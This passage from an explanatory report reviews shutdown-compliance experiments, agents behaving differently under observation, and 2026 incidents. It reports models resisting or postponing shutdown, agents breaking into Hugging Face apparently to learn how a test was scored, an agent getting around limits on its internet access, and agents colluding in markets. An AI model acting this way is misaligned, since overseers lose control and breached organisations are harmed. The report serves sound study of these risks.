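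The models' explanations are only a rough guide to why they did not comply. Another AI model classified 12% of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench, and about a quarter of those on SWE-chat, as putting the task first. But 52% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason. On SWE-chat, more than 18% of the responses counted as non-compliant agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing shutdown.

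By the standard set out above, the study varied the reason for a request and the model's ability to verify it. The requests included no information about what would happen to a model that carried on. The researchers blocked any further work the models proposed, and didn't test whether a model would try to prevent a request. They note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would count as fully compliant.

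### Unauthorised actions in 2026

Outside these experiments, AI companies have had to respond to their own agents, sometimes only after the agents had done damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It later paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in August. Anadolu Agency reported a similar disclosure by Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations in misconfigured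 tests going back to April. In August, Anthropic said that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after another agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved a release planned for October because the new model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests. These cases don't test whether such responses deter agents, because nobody compared agents that expected a response with agents that didn't.

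### Reasons for behaving differently under observation

Even an experiment that changed only the chance of detection would be hard to interpret. A model that behaves better when told that people are watching may have inferred that misbehaviour would no longer benefit it, but it may also have taken the mention of monitoring as a hint about what its users want, or recognised that it is in a test.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told AI agents making market decisions that their behaviour, their thoughts or both would be monitored. Collusion generally became less severe, but only marginally. Among agents implicitly prompted to collude, those told their thoughts would be monitored colluded significantly more than those given no such warning, which a simple account of deterrence would not predict.

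A warning's wording alone can also affect a model. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) uses the same vocabulary in each condition to control for this. Some agents read that researchers are observing, recording and evaluating them, and others read that nobody is. However, the second group also reads that it is completely isolated in a closed sandbox, a contained test environment. A difference between the groups could therefore come from the stated isolation instead of the stated lack of observers.

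Models may recognise shutdown experiments in particular as tests. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs where it did not comply immediately. The figure was 89% when the instructions had mentioned shutdown in advance, though this was based on far fewer failures. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench once the transcripts included the shutdown exchange, compared with 0.79 for SWE-chat. The SWE-chat average is close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use, so recorded conversations may make better tests, but these estimates don't show whether the tested model itself recognised the test.

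Trained models also may not be the optimal planners that the theorems assume. A model that ignores a larger penalty may value its goal more than avoiding the penalty, or it may never have compared the two. Similarly, a model that complies may not have calculated that complying is the better option. Clark regards it as an open question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost at all. A system that doesn't would have no reason to weigh that cost against the risk of resisting, though penalties during training could still change its behavior.
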